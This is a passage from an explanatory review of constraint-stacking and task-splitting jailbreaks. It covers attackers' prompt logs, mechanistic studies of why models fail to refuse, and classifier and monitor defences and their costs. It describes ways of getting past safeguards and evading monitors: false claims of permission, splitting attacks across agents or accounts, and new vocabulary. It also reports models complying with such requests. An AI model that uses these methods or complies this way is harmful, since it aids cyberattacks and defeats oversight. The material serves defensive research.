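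DecompBench tests actions rather than text, so it is further from constraint stacking than the earlier tests. Its subtasks don't limit what an answer may contain, and the harm lies in the final state of the databases and files. Monitoring is easier in one respect than with two unconnected chats, because the results of all the subtasks accumulate in the same workplace, where a monitor outside the model could inspect them.

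### What attackers do in practice

Attackers have used task splitting outside the laboratory. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers divided a complex cyberattack into phases and subtasks, which they ran over many interactions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

Broader evidence comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, which collected the prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' machines. According to the report, safeguards provided little protection, and attackers seldom needed ingenuity to get past them. "Most of the time", the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

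Talos gives no figures for how common each method was, but it describes false or unverified claims to own the target as "one of the most common". Many attackers also succeeded by describing their work as a security competition or as part of a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay people to report flaws. Talos lists splitting risky work across sessions and files as another effective method, but doesn't indicate how often attackers used it. Decomposition attacks therefore do occur in the logs, but plain claims of permission appear to be more common.

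The clearest case of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that could run an intrusion from start to finish without human help. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, and none had the full objective. Talos found successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that any model had objected. It attributes the models' compliance to the division of labour, since each request looked harmless by itself.

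That explanation is plausible, but the logs aren't enough to confirm it. In the same report, models complied with much more obvious requests after an unsupported claim of permission, so the models behind Hephaestus might have complied without the splitting. DecompBench is better evidence because it gave the same agents both the whole task and the pieces.

Models sometimes resisted. In several cases they required proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems. One model objected to helping an attacker build tools that flood websites with traffic, but only after supplying the basic version. Another attacker, refused by one model, switched to a model without safeguards and got the same help there.

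Talos had the logs because the attackers made mistakes, so the sample probably also under-represents careful attackers. If someone spread a task over several machines or accounts, any one log would contain only part of it, and that part might look innocent to an analyst as well as to a model. Task splitting could therefore be more common than it appears from the logs.

Talos's list of methods for getting past safeguards does not include constraint stacking. Attackers have little reason to do the extra work of stacking constraints as long as an unverified claim of permission works so often.

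## Why does a model that follows each instruction miss the pattern?

Many models can combine the parts of a prompt and still help with a harmful aim they would refuse if the user stated it openly. Researchers have offered four main explanations. The model's training to follow instructions may outweigh its training to refuse. Its safety training may not cover requests in this form. Harmless material may weaken the internal signal that leads to a refusal. The earlier turns of a conversation may make the last one look harmless.

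No published study appears to have tested any of these explanations on constraint stacking. The evidence comes from other attacks, and much of it was gathered on fairly small open models because outside researchers can't examine the internals of commercial ones.

### Competing objectives

The first explanation is a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, which Wei and colleagues also used to explain refusal suppression. In a stack, each harmless constraint adds a reason to comply, since training penalises a model for ignoring ordinary instructions. A refusal can break nearly all of these constraints at once. If the newspaper's chatbot refuses the second reader's request, for example, it hasn't given her five letters, an instrument or anything that ends in "o".

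Wei and colleagues suggest that rules against apologies and disclaimers make the usual opening words of a refusal less likely, so the response begins in some other way. They suggest that if it begins as an answer, pre-training strongly favours continuing, because text that starts to answer a question seldom turns into a refusal halfway through.

On 32 harmful requests, such rules raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 3% to 25%, and reversing the rules reduced the rate to zero. Because the requests stayed the same, this is causal evidence that the content of the rules changed the model's behaviour. It doesn't show what happened inside GPT-4, and Wei and colleagues call the evidence for their explanation indirect.

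They also argue that making models larger won't remove the conflict. The published training method for an earlier OpenAI model rewarded it for staying close to the base model even while it learned to refuse, so safety was one of several goals. This shows that there is a trade-off, but not how often the other goals override safety.

Two nearly identical constraints could test this explanation. "If you name an instrument, write it in lower case" and "Reply with the name of an instrument in lower case" allow the same instruments, but a refusal breaks only the second. If competing objectives are the cause, a stack of constraints like the second should produce fewer refusals than a stack of constraints like the first.

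This explanation is incomplete, because objectives can compete only if the model detects something to refuse. None of Fu and colleagues' fragments ruled out a refusal, yet models still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful aims. Constraints that penalise refusal may make the problem worse, but it also occurs without them.

### Narrow safety training

Wei and colleagues called their second explanation mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a kind of input that its safety training never included, and respond competently but without caution. A model that learned to refuse by training on openly stated requests might do this when the aim is spread over several constraints.

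To test this, researchers have to change the form of a request while keeping its meaning. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) counts two inputs as semantically equivalent if they convey the same core meaning and are equally harmful. A clearly specified change, such as translating the text or splitting it over several turns, can preserve the core meaning. Safety generalises across a set of equivalent inputs if a safe response to one guarantees a safe response to the others.

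The models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, didn't meet this standard. On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when the text arrived in one turn and 24.1% when the same text arrived over several turns. The averages are close, but results differed widely between models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. An early version of GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern in one set of tests, where attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a single turn and 4% over several. Some of that drop may have come from the model failing to decode the request, which the scoring counts as safe.

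Splitting the words across images had a clearer effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack succeeded 1% of the time with plain text, 0% with the same words in one image, and 25% with the words split across several images.

Broomfield and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect. They had GPT-4o restate the core intent of each input as a plain English instruction, and blocked the original if the model refused the restated version. The success rate of attacks that hid a request in images fell from 44% to 6%. GPT-4o had therefore learned to refuse most of these requests, but didn't apply that training when the requests were hidden in images.

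This is an intervention, so it's stronger evidence than a comparison between models. But the restating step both puts the input into a familiar form and makes the model work out what the input is for. Either change could explain the improvement, and the second might matter more for a stack of constraints.

A constraint stack also doesn't meet the definition of equivalence. "What is today's answer?" and a request for a five-letter instrument with keys don't mean the same thing, even if both lead to "piano". A model could therefore respond consistently to every rewording of an open request and still fail to recognize a constraint stack.

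*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* presents its test of combined attacks as further evidence of narrow training. The attack success rate on GPT-oss-20b rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with three. Although the test used 70 prompts, these rates are the shares of harm categories in which an attack succeeded, one of seven and five of seven. If the two conditions were equally effective, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The paper also reports a separate result for only one of the three techniques, so it doesn't establish that the model could withstand each of them alone.

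One pair of techniques worked as well as all three together. The paper attributes the increase to "saturation" of the model's reasoning, an explanation close to the overload hypothesis, but doesn't measure saturation. Competing objectives could also explain the result.

A better test of these two explanations would keep every constraint and add one sentence that states the aim openly. The model should then refuse if the unfamiliar form is the problem, but many of the harmful answers should remain if the constraints suppress refusal.

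### Does the model register the harm?

The competing-objectives explanation implies that the model detects the harm internally but doesn't refuse, while the narrow-training explanation implies that it may not detect the harm at all.

Researchers can look for this difference in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They average the activations for a set of harmful prompts, subtract the average for a set of harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction, v. For a new prompt with activation h, the product h · v measures how strongly the activation points along v.

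*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured two such directions. One, taken at the end of the user's instruction, tracks whether the model registers harm. The other, taken just before the response begins, tracks whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful attacks that gave the model a persona left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal, which is consistent with the competing-objectives explanation. Attacks that hid the request in computer code suppressed both signals, which fits the narrow-training explanation.

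A third kind of attack, which repeatedly rephrased the request, fits neither explanation. It suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal, and the model complied anyway. The two signals evidently do not fully explain why a model refuses.

These measurements are correlations, so Chua and colleagues then trained the model so that harmful inputs would activate both signals together. The average attack success rate fell from 43% to 9%, but ordinary refusal training on the same data accounts for much of this drop. On the three attacks that didn't use code, average success fell from 46% to 6% with ordinary training and to 3% with the new method. The separation between harm and refusal is therefore a plausible cause of some failures, but the evidence for it is weaker than the drop from 43% to 9% suggests.

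The code attack was the exception. Its success rate rose from 35% to 46% after ordinary training and fell only to 29% with the new method. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens an existing harm signal, but these prompts produced almost none.

Taking the same measurements on a stack of constraints would help decide between the two explanations. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-oss-20b usually missed the harm at low effort, which points towards narrow training, but this evidence comes from the model's written reasoning rather than its activations.

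Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal often returned once the model was writing its answer, too late to change the result. Because the final answer in constraint stacking is itself restricted, the model might register the harm while writing it, even if nothing in the prompt activated the signal.

### Dilution of the refusal signal

A model may also detect harm at first and lose the signal later. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning made reasoning models much less likely to refuse a harmful request, an effect the paper calls refusal dilution.

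The proposed mechanism depends on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. As harmless reasoning accumulates, the words of the harmful request receive a smaller share of the attention, and the refusal signal weakens until it can no longer produce a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues first checked that the signal controls refusal in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. Removing the refusal direction from the model's activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it reduced compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then gave the model the same harmless reasoning, cut to six lengths between about 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests and stayed nearly constant for harmless ones.

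The researchers set the length of the reasoning themselves, so this is causal evidence that longer reasoning weakened the refusal signal in this model. The role of attention is less certain. Attention to the harmful request fell as the reasoning grew, but this is only a correlation. The researchers also disabled six of the attention heads (components that each assign their own weights) where this decline was clearest. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did. So those heads support refusal, but their loss of attention may not explain the effect of length. A more direct test would be to restore the attention during long reasoning and check whether refusals return.

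The signal may also be a less reliable measure in other reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that removing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in four of them, but less consistently than in models that answer immediately. Removing the direction also typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so it seems to be involved in more than refusal.

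Dilution poorly explains why a model misses the pattern in a short stack of constraints. Fu and colleagues found that most of the gap between stated and inferred aims appeared in prompts of a few sentences. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the prompt contains a harmful passage that can lose the model's attention, but a stack of individually harmless instructions has no such passage.

If dilution contributes, adding harmless material around an unchanged set of constraints should make refusals rarer. Dilution should hardly affect a stack of four short instructions that the model answers with little reasoning.

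### Drift over a conversation

When the constraints arrive over several turns, the model's earlier answers may make each new request look like a small step in a harmless discussion.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of this inside two versions of Llama 3 8B, the standard model and one with extra training, known as circuit breakers, that disrupts the model's processing when it begins to produce harmful text. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless answers by the model's activations. It was more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind, all from single-turn exchanges.

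They then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful answer, kept that answer fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model had in its input. With more turns, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

Two further experiments give only partial support to the idea that the model's own answers led it to produce harmful output. When the researchers put the whole conversation into a single user prompt, without the markers that identify the model's replies, the results were almost identical. When they prevented the model from using its earlier replies, the share of harmful output rose in some conversations and changed little in others. The content of the conversation mattered, and in several cases the user's messages seem to have mattered most.

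These experiments show that context changes how the model represents an answer, but not that this change caused the model to comply. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that, because the classifier was trained on single exchanges, it may have responded partly to the presence of a conversation rather than to the absence of harm.

Their results are also consistent with narrow training as an explanation. In earlier tests, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, but automated multi-turn attacks on the same model succeeded 54% of the time. A defence developed on single exchanges may not extend to conversations.

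*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a subject other than harm. The researchers identified a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. In one role-play, the model appeared to claim spiritual powers. By the end, the direction had reversed for questions about that subject, and the model's accuracy on them had fallen from 78% to 0%. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

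The researchers replayed a script for this conversation, so Gemma hadn't written its own side. In another test, a conversation that Gemma did take part in had much the same effect as a replayed one. Stories that were clearly fiction had a much weaker effect. When a script had two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. This looks more like the model adapting to a role than its judgement gradually weakening. Lampinen and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that these representations cause the answers, and they didn't test refusals.

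Changing a request between turns may hurt a model's performance more than adding turns does. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), AI agents scored 0.78 on harmless tasks when they received the whole request at once. They scored 0.73 when the request came first and later turns only confirmed it, but 0.47 when the request changed over the same number of turns. An attacker who adds constraints one at a time also changes the request at each turn, though not necessarily in ways that confuse the model.

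Reminders may reverse some of this drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit as conflicting style requests accumulated, then complied as soon as the user restated the limit. But a reminder of a safety rule might help whatever the cause of the failure, so its success wouldn't show that drift was responsible. A more specific test would hide the model's earlier answers while keeping every constraint. If those answers caused the failure, the model should start refusing again. This kind of drift can't explain failures when all the constraints arrive in a single prompt, because there are no earlier answers.

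### Why more reasoning helps in some tests and hurts in others

Fu and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b refused more inferred aims when it reasoned for longer, but Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning weakened refusal. Part of this conflict may be due to the very different amounts of reasoning in the two studies. Fu and colleagues' high setting averaged about 600 tokens, while Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal signal at lengths from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. A model could become safer over the first few hundred tokens and less safe over the next several thousand.

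Another difference is that in Fu and colleagues' tests the model had to reason about the fragments that implied the harmful aim, while in the dilution experiments it reasoned about a puzzle unrelated to the harm.

But reasoning about the request isn't always enough. In a pilot test by Zhao and colleagues, the model s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. A model can reason about how to fulfil a request without considering whether it should. It can also consider the harm and then justify answering anyway, as Mao and colleagues observed.

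The most direct evidence that content matters comes from *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, which changed only the first sentence of a model's reasoning about a request for help with a crime. The model's compliance score averaged 0.98 out of 1 over 15 attempts when that sentence presented the request as something the model was trying to figure out, and 0 when a sentence of about the same length noted that someone was asking for the information. However, another opening that presented the request as the model's own problem scored only 0.18. The researchers had also chosen prompts on which the outcome varied a lot between attempts.

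Reasoning also needs a clear rule to apply. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. In many tests with an unambiguous rule, such as an instruction to ignore part of the input, the attack success rate approached zero as the models reasoned for longer. The rate didn't fall reliably for requests that might or might not breach a safety policy, because attackers found wordings that left it unclear whether the policy applied. A stack of constraints is more like these ambiguous requests, since each instruction is permitted and the breach depends on what they produce together.

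McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra reasoning does more to help a model resist an attack when its training data resembles the attack's components. One model gained little from longer reasoning about manipulated images until the researchers trained its image-processing component to withstand such manipulation. If the same is true of text, longer reasoning may help against constraint stacking, because the components are ordinary sentences that any current model understands and only their combination is unfamiliar.

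A general instruction to reason seems to do little. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to prompts for models from four families, and over-refusal rates changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others. Fu and colleagues' more specific reminder to consider the combined information worked much better, but they were trying to prevent harmful answers rather than over-refusal, so the comparison is only suggestive.

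Raising a model's reasoning-effort setting does not necessarily make it reason about safety. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests to GPT-5-mini at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort, a range of only four requests. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made smaller open models more resistant to prompt injection, but less secure when attackers could see the intermediate steps.

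A model can reason at length about each constraint in a stack without considering the stack's purpose. The newspaper's chatbot could use hundreds of tokens to check that "piano" has five letters, ends in "o" and names an instrument with keys, and never compare the word with the day's answer. Researchers could test whether this matters by keeping the length of the reasoning constant and directing it either at the individual constraints or at their combined effect. If refusals rise only when the model reasons about the combined effect, more time to reason won't be enough unless the model uses it that way.

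## Which defences judge the whole, and what do they cost?

A model may fail to detect the combined effect of a set of constraints, so developers add separate checks. Some examine a single message, while others examine a reply together with the request, a whole conversation, or everything an account has sent over time. A check that examines more text can catch more forms of constraint stacking, but it usually needs more computing and more of the users' data.

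No published test of these defences appears to have used constraint stacks. The tests used other jailbreaks and decomposition attacks, so their success rates don't directly apply to constraint stacks.

### One message at a time

The simplest safeguard classifier reads either the user's prompt or the model's answer. If the whole stack is in one prompt, a check on the prompt covers all the constraints, but it has to make the same inference that models often fail to make. Checking the answer is easier, because the answer itself is restricted. The newspaper could block every reply that contains the word "piano", which would defeat the second reader's four instructions but would also block the reply to someone who asks which instrument Chopin mostly wrote for.

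Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented system of this kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them.

1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about which content is permitted and which is restricted. The company's own summary, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of recipes for mustard, which the rules allow, and recipes for mustard gas, which they don't.
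2. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category of the constitution, along with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Developers train two classifiers on the results, plus a collection of harmless text. One classifier reads prompts and the other reads answers.

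The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates

pₜ = P(the complete answer is harmful | its first t tokens)

and it stops the answer once pₜ passes a threshold. If a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, a difference small enough to be chance. The constitution in this test covered only chemical weapons, so the classifiers would not have blocked a stack aimed at any other subject.

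Human attackers are a harder test than generated prompts. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by people competing for a reward, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected model for a week. Of the 339 people who tried, one found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader to show them when they were succeeding and that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, advantages a real attacker would not have.

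### The answer together with the request

Some answers look harmless without the request that gives them their meaning. Suppose the puzzle reader gives the chatbot a numbered list of instruments, with the piano at number 7, and asks only for the number of the one that fits her clues. The chatbot replies "7", and a filter that searches for the word "piano" doesn't catch it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses of this sort in Anthropic's first system. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer in terms that only the request explained. Scattering the pieces resembles constraint stacking, but the pieces form a harmful request instead of limiting an answer. These disguises made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell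 from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with another. A stack of ordinary constraints might not have this drawback, because it doesn't need to disguise anything.

Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer, as the model writes it, alongside the conversation that led to it. The researchers then looked for ways to reduce the computation this required. In their comparison, they counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

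| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading the answer in context roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. But the counts are so small that if the first two systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The three systems that read answers in context together had 8 vulnerabilities in almost a million attempts. That is better evidence, but the systems protected different models and the rewards for attackers changed between tests.

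The reduction in compute is much clearer. In the two-stage system, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 helps make the decision. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1% to the compute used.

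The same article describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% comes from comparing that rate with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 test, which was a different measurement. In the table, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is closer to a third, a smaller achievement than the saving in computing. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

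A probe could be especially useful against constraint stacks. Chua and colleagues found that a model's internal harm signal often returned while it was writing a harmful answer. By then it was too late for the model to refuse, but a probe could still stop the answer. A probe would help less where the activations contain almost no such signal, as in their tests with requests hidden in code.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

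### A whole conversation

An exchange classifier that also reads the earlier turns can in principle catch constraints that arrive one at a time. In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors to do this by following a sequence of requests as it grows.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, show that a monitor detects a split-up attack much more reliably when it has all the steps together. They had GPT-4.1 mini read the transcripts of AI agents and judge whether each agent was working on a forbidden hacking exercise. When an attacker split the exercise into steps within one conversation, the monitor caught essentially every attack, with false alarms in about 5% of harmless sessions. When the attacker spread the steps across separate accounts, the same monitor caught far fewer.

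Having a language model reread an agent's work at every step is slow and expensive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads the agent's activations token by token and carries information forward. Trained on more than a million labelled passages, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. With an extra processor to run it, the classifier slowed the system's output by 0.6%. The researchers work for Reflection AI, which developed the classifier. They set its threshold to allow false alarms in up to 5% of harmless sessions, which would be far too many if every alarm blocked a user.

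### An account over time

The puzzle reader who used two conversations got one list of instruments from each. A monitor can connect the lists only if it keeps a record of her account's activity.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of such records, first measured how well a classifier could do without a record. It used the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a public safeguard classifier, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces of split-up tasks. Training it on the same kinds of attack raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless prompts came from questions on similar subjects that models normally answer, so the classifier couldn't rely on topic alone.

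The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and gave them to a language model to judge together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the much smaller Llama Guard, so a longer record helps most when the judge is capable enough to find the pattern in it. An attacker can also hide the harmful prompts among harmless ones. This defeats a monitor that reads only the latest messages, and it also made detection from the selected prompts less accurate, though to a lesser degree.

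Another drawback of selecting by suspicion is that if each stacked constraint really is harmless, it gets a low score and never enters the record.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) avoids this by tracking what an account has received, whether or not any single conversation looked suspicious. Experts list the components of each known type of attack. A language model reads the answers in each conversation and ticks off the components they supply, and the system flags the account when it has enough ticks. The ticks never expire, which is close to Spera's theorem, where a collection can only grow.

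Three monitors were tested on 336 histories. Recall is the share of attacks that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

| What the monitor judges | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The checklist for the account | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement came from simply combining conversations, and the checklist added only three percentage points. The checklist was the more reliable method when the attacker flooded the history with copies of old messages, because a second tick for the same component changes nothing. But the experts have to anticipate the attack, and an honest customer with varied work would slowly collect ticks too. An attacker can also get an empty checklist by opening a new account.

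### Many accounts at once

In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues mainly propose a monitor that compares requests across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score, then groups the request with others of similar meaning from any user. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few requests reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

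The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic and compared this monitor with one that reads a single conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

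Each attack contains many requests and counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of them, which favours both monitors. Comparing accounts helps, but both monitors catch fewer attacks when harmless traffic increases, and a large company would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

The method also depends on the pieces of an attack being similar. In two months of testing, six people with full knowledge of the monitor found that new file names or vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups. The researchers changed the system to search neighbouring groups too. That wouldn't obviously help with Liao and colleagues' robotics example, in which one question is about battery chemistry and another is about motor torque. The puzzle reader's two questions are both about instruments, so they would probably be grouped together, along with music students'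 questions. A company also can't group a request with one that the attacker sent to a competitor's model.

A company has to keep requests to compare them over time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and that this policy "carries real costs" in its relations with customers.

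### How well protected products hold up

Companies rarely disclose exactly which of these checks a product uses, but outsiders can test the product by attacking it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research nonprofit FAR.AI did this with four leading models in July 2026. Its researchers divided known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They then estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

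Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were each jailbroken for under $300. For Grok, an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58 to find, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24.

These prices assume an attacker with little skill. In some models, expert adjustments increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for testing versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so FAR.AI already knew one of the two strongest products, but the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, did equally well.

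The leaderboard is only indirect evidence about constraint stacking, because every building block was already part of a jailbreak. A classifier trained on known jailbreaks could do very well on this test and still miss a stack of ordinary instructions.

More recent results are similarly uneven. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November 2026, jailbreak attempts for requests about chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries with the first model and 12 with the second. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict FAR.AI's. In a public competition later that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

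### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 95% of the malicious conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 0.94% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

In general, if b is the share of conversations that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

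share of flags that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all 100 malicious conversations, less than 1% of the conversations it flagged would be malicious. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, as the next table shows with the detection rate held at 95%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are right |
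|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The precision of about 95% for *Magnet* is possible only because attacks made up a large part of the test. If they made up half, the checklist had a false-alarm rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, if 1 account in 10,000 were malicious, only about 0.2% of the checklist's flags would be right. Isak and Dressman counted failed attack attempts as harmless histories, so ordinary customers might set off the checklist less often.

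Low precision matters less when a flag only triggers a second check. Nearly all of the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe passes on is presumably harmless, but users notice only if the second stage also flags it. If a second monitor had the same error rates as the one in the example and made its mistakes independently, requiring both flags would leave about 90 malicious conversations and 100 harmless ones. Real monitors make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

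Constraint-stacking attacks are hard to pick out because ordinary professional prompts, such as companies' system messages, stack constraints too. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, every attack used at least five constraints, and one ordinary prompt in ten did too. A filter that flagged prompts with five or more constraints would catch every attack, but only about 1 in 1,000 flagged prompts would be an attack.

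A monitor works better if it checks what the constraints have in common. But the people whose constraints converge on a dangerous subject are mostly chemists, doctors and security engineers doing their jobs. As the theory of leakage predicts, a defence reduces usefulness most where honest and malicious users want the same facts. The model itself is also most likely to over-refuse these professionals, and a classifier can block requests that the model would have answered.

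### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic took a leading model offline because of a disagreement about one such request. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and offered Claude Mythos 5, a version without them, only to trusted organisations. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing national security. Anthropic could not tell US citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone.

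The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. According to *AISN #76*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for security flaws in software, a use Anthropic's safeguards were supposed to block. If that report is right, the government had reason to worry that a promised protection didn't work and that someone with worse intentions could bypass it too.

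Anthropic replied that the supposed jailbreak amounted to giving the model a particular codebase and asking it to "fix any software flaws". This had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and monitor use closely enough to stop the ones that succeed. It said that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, hardly any new model could stay on the market.

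Katie Moussouris, a security expert, gave the most specific public account, which Willison quotes in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*. Anthropic had shown her the government's report, and she said the company wasn't paying her. Researchers gave Fable 5 flawed code and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they then asked it to "fix this code", it complied. Through several further steps, partly by hand, they turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, and argues that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

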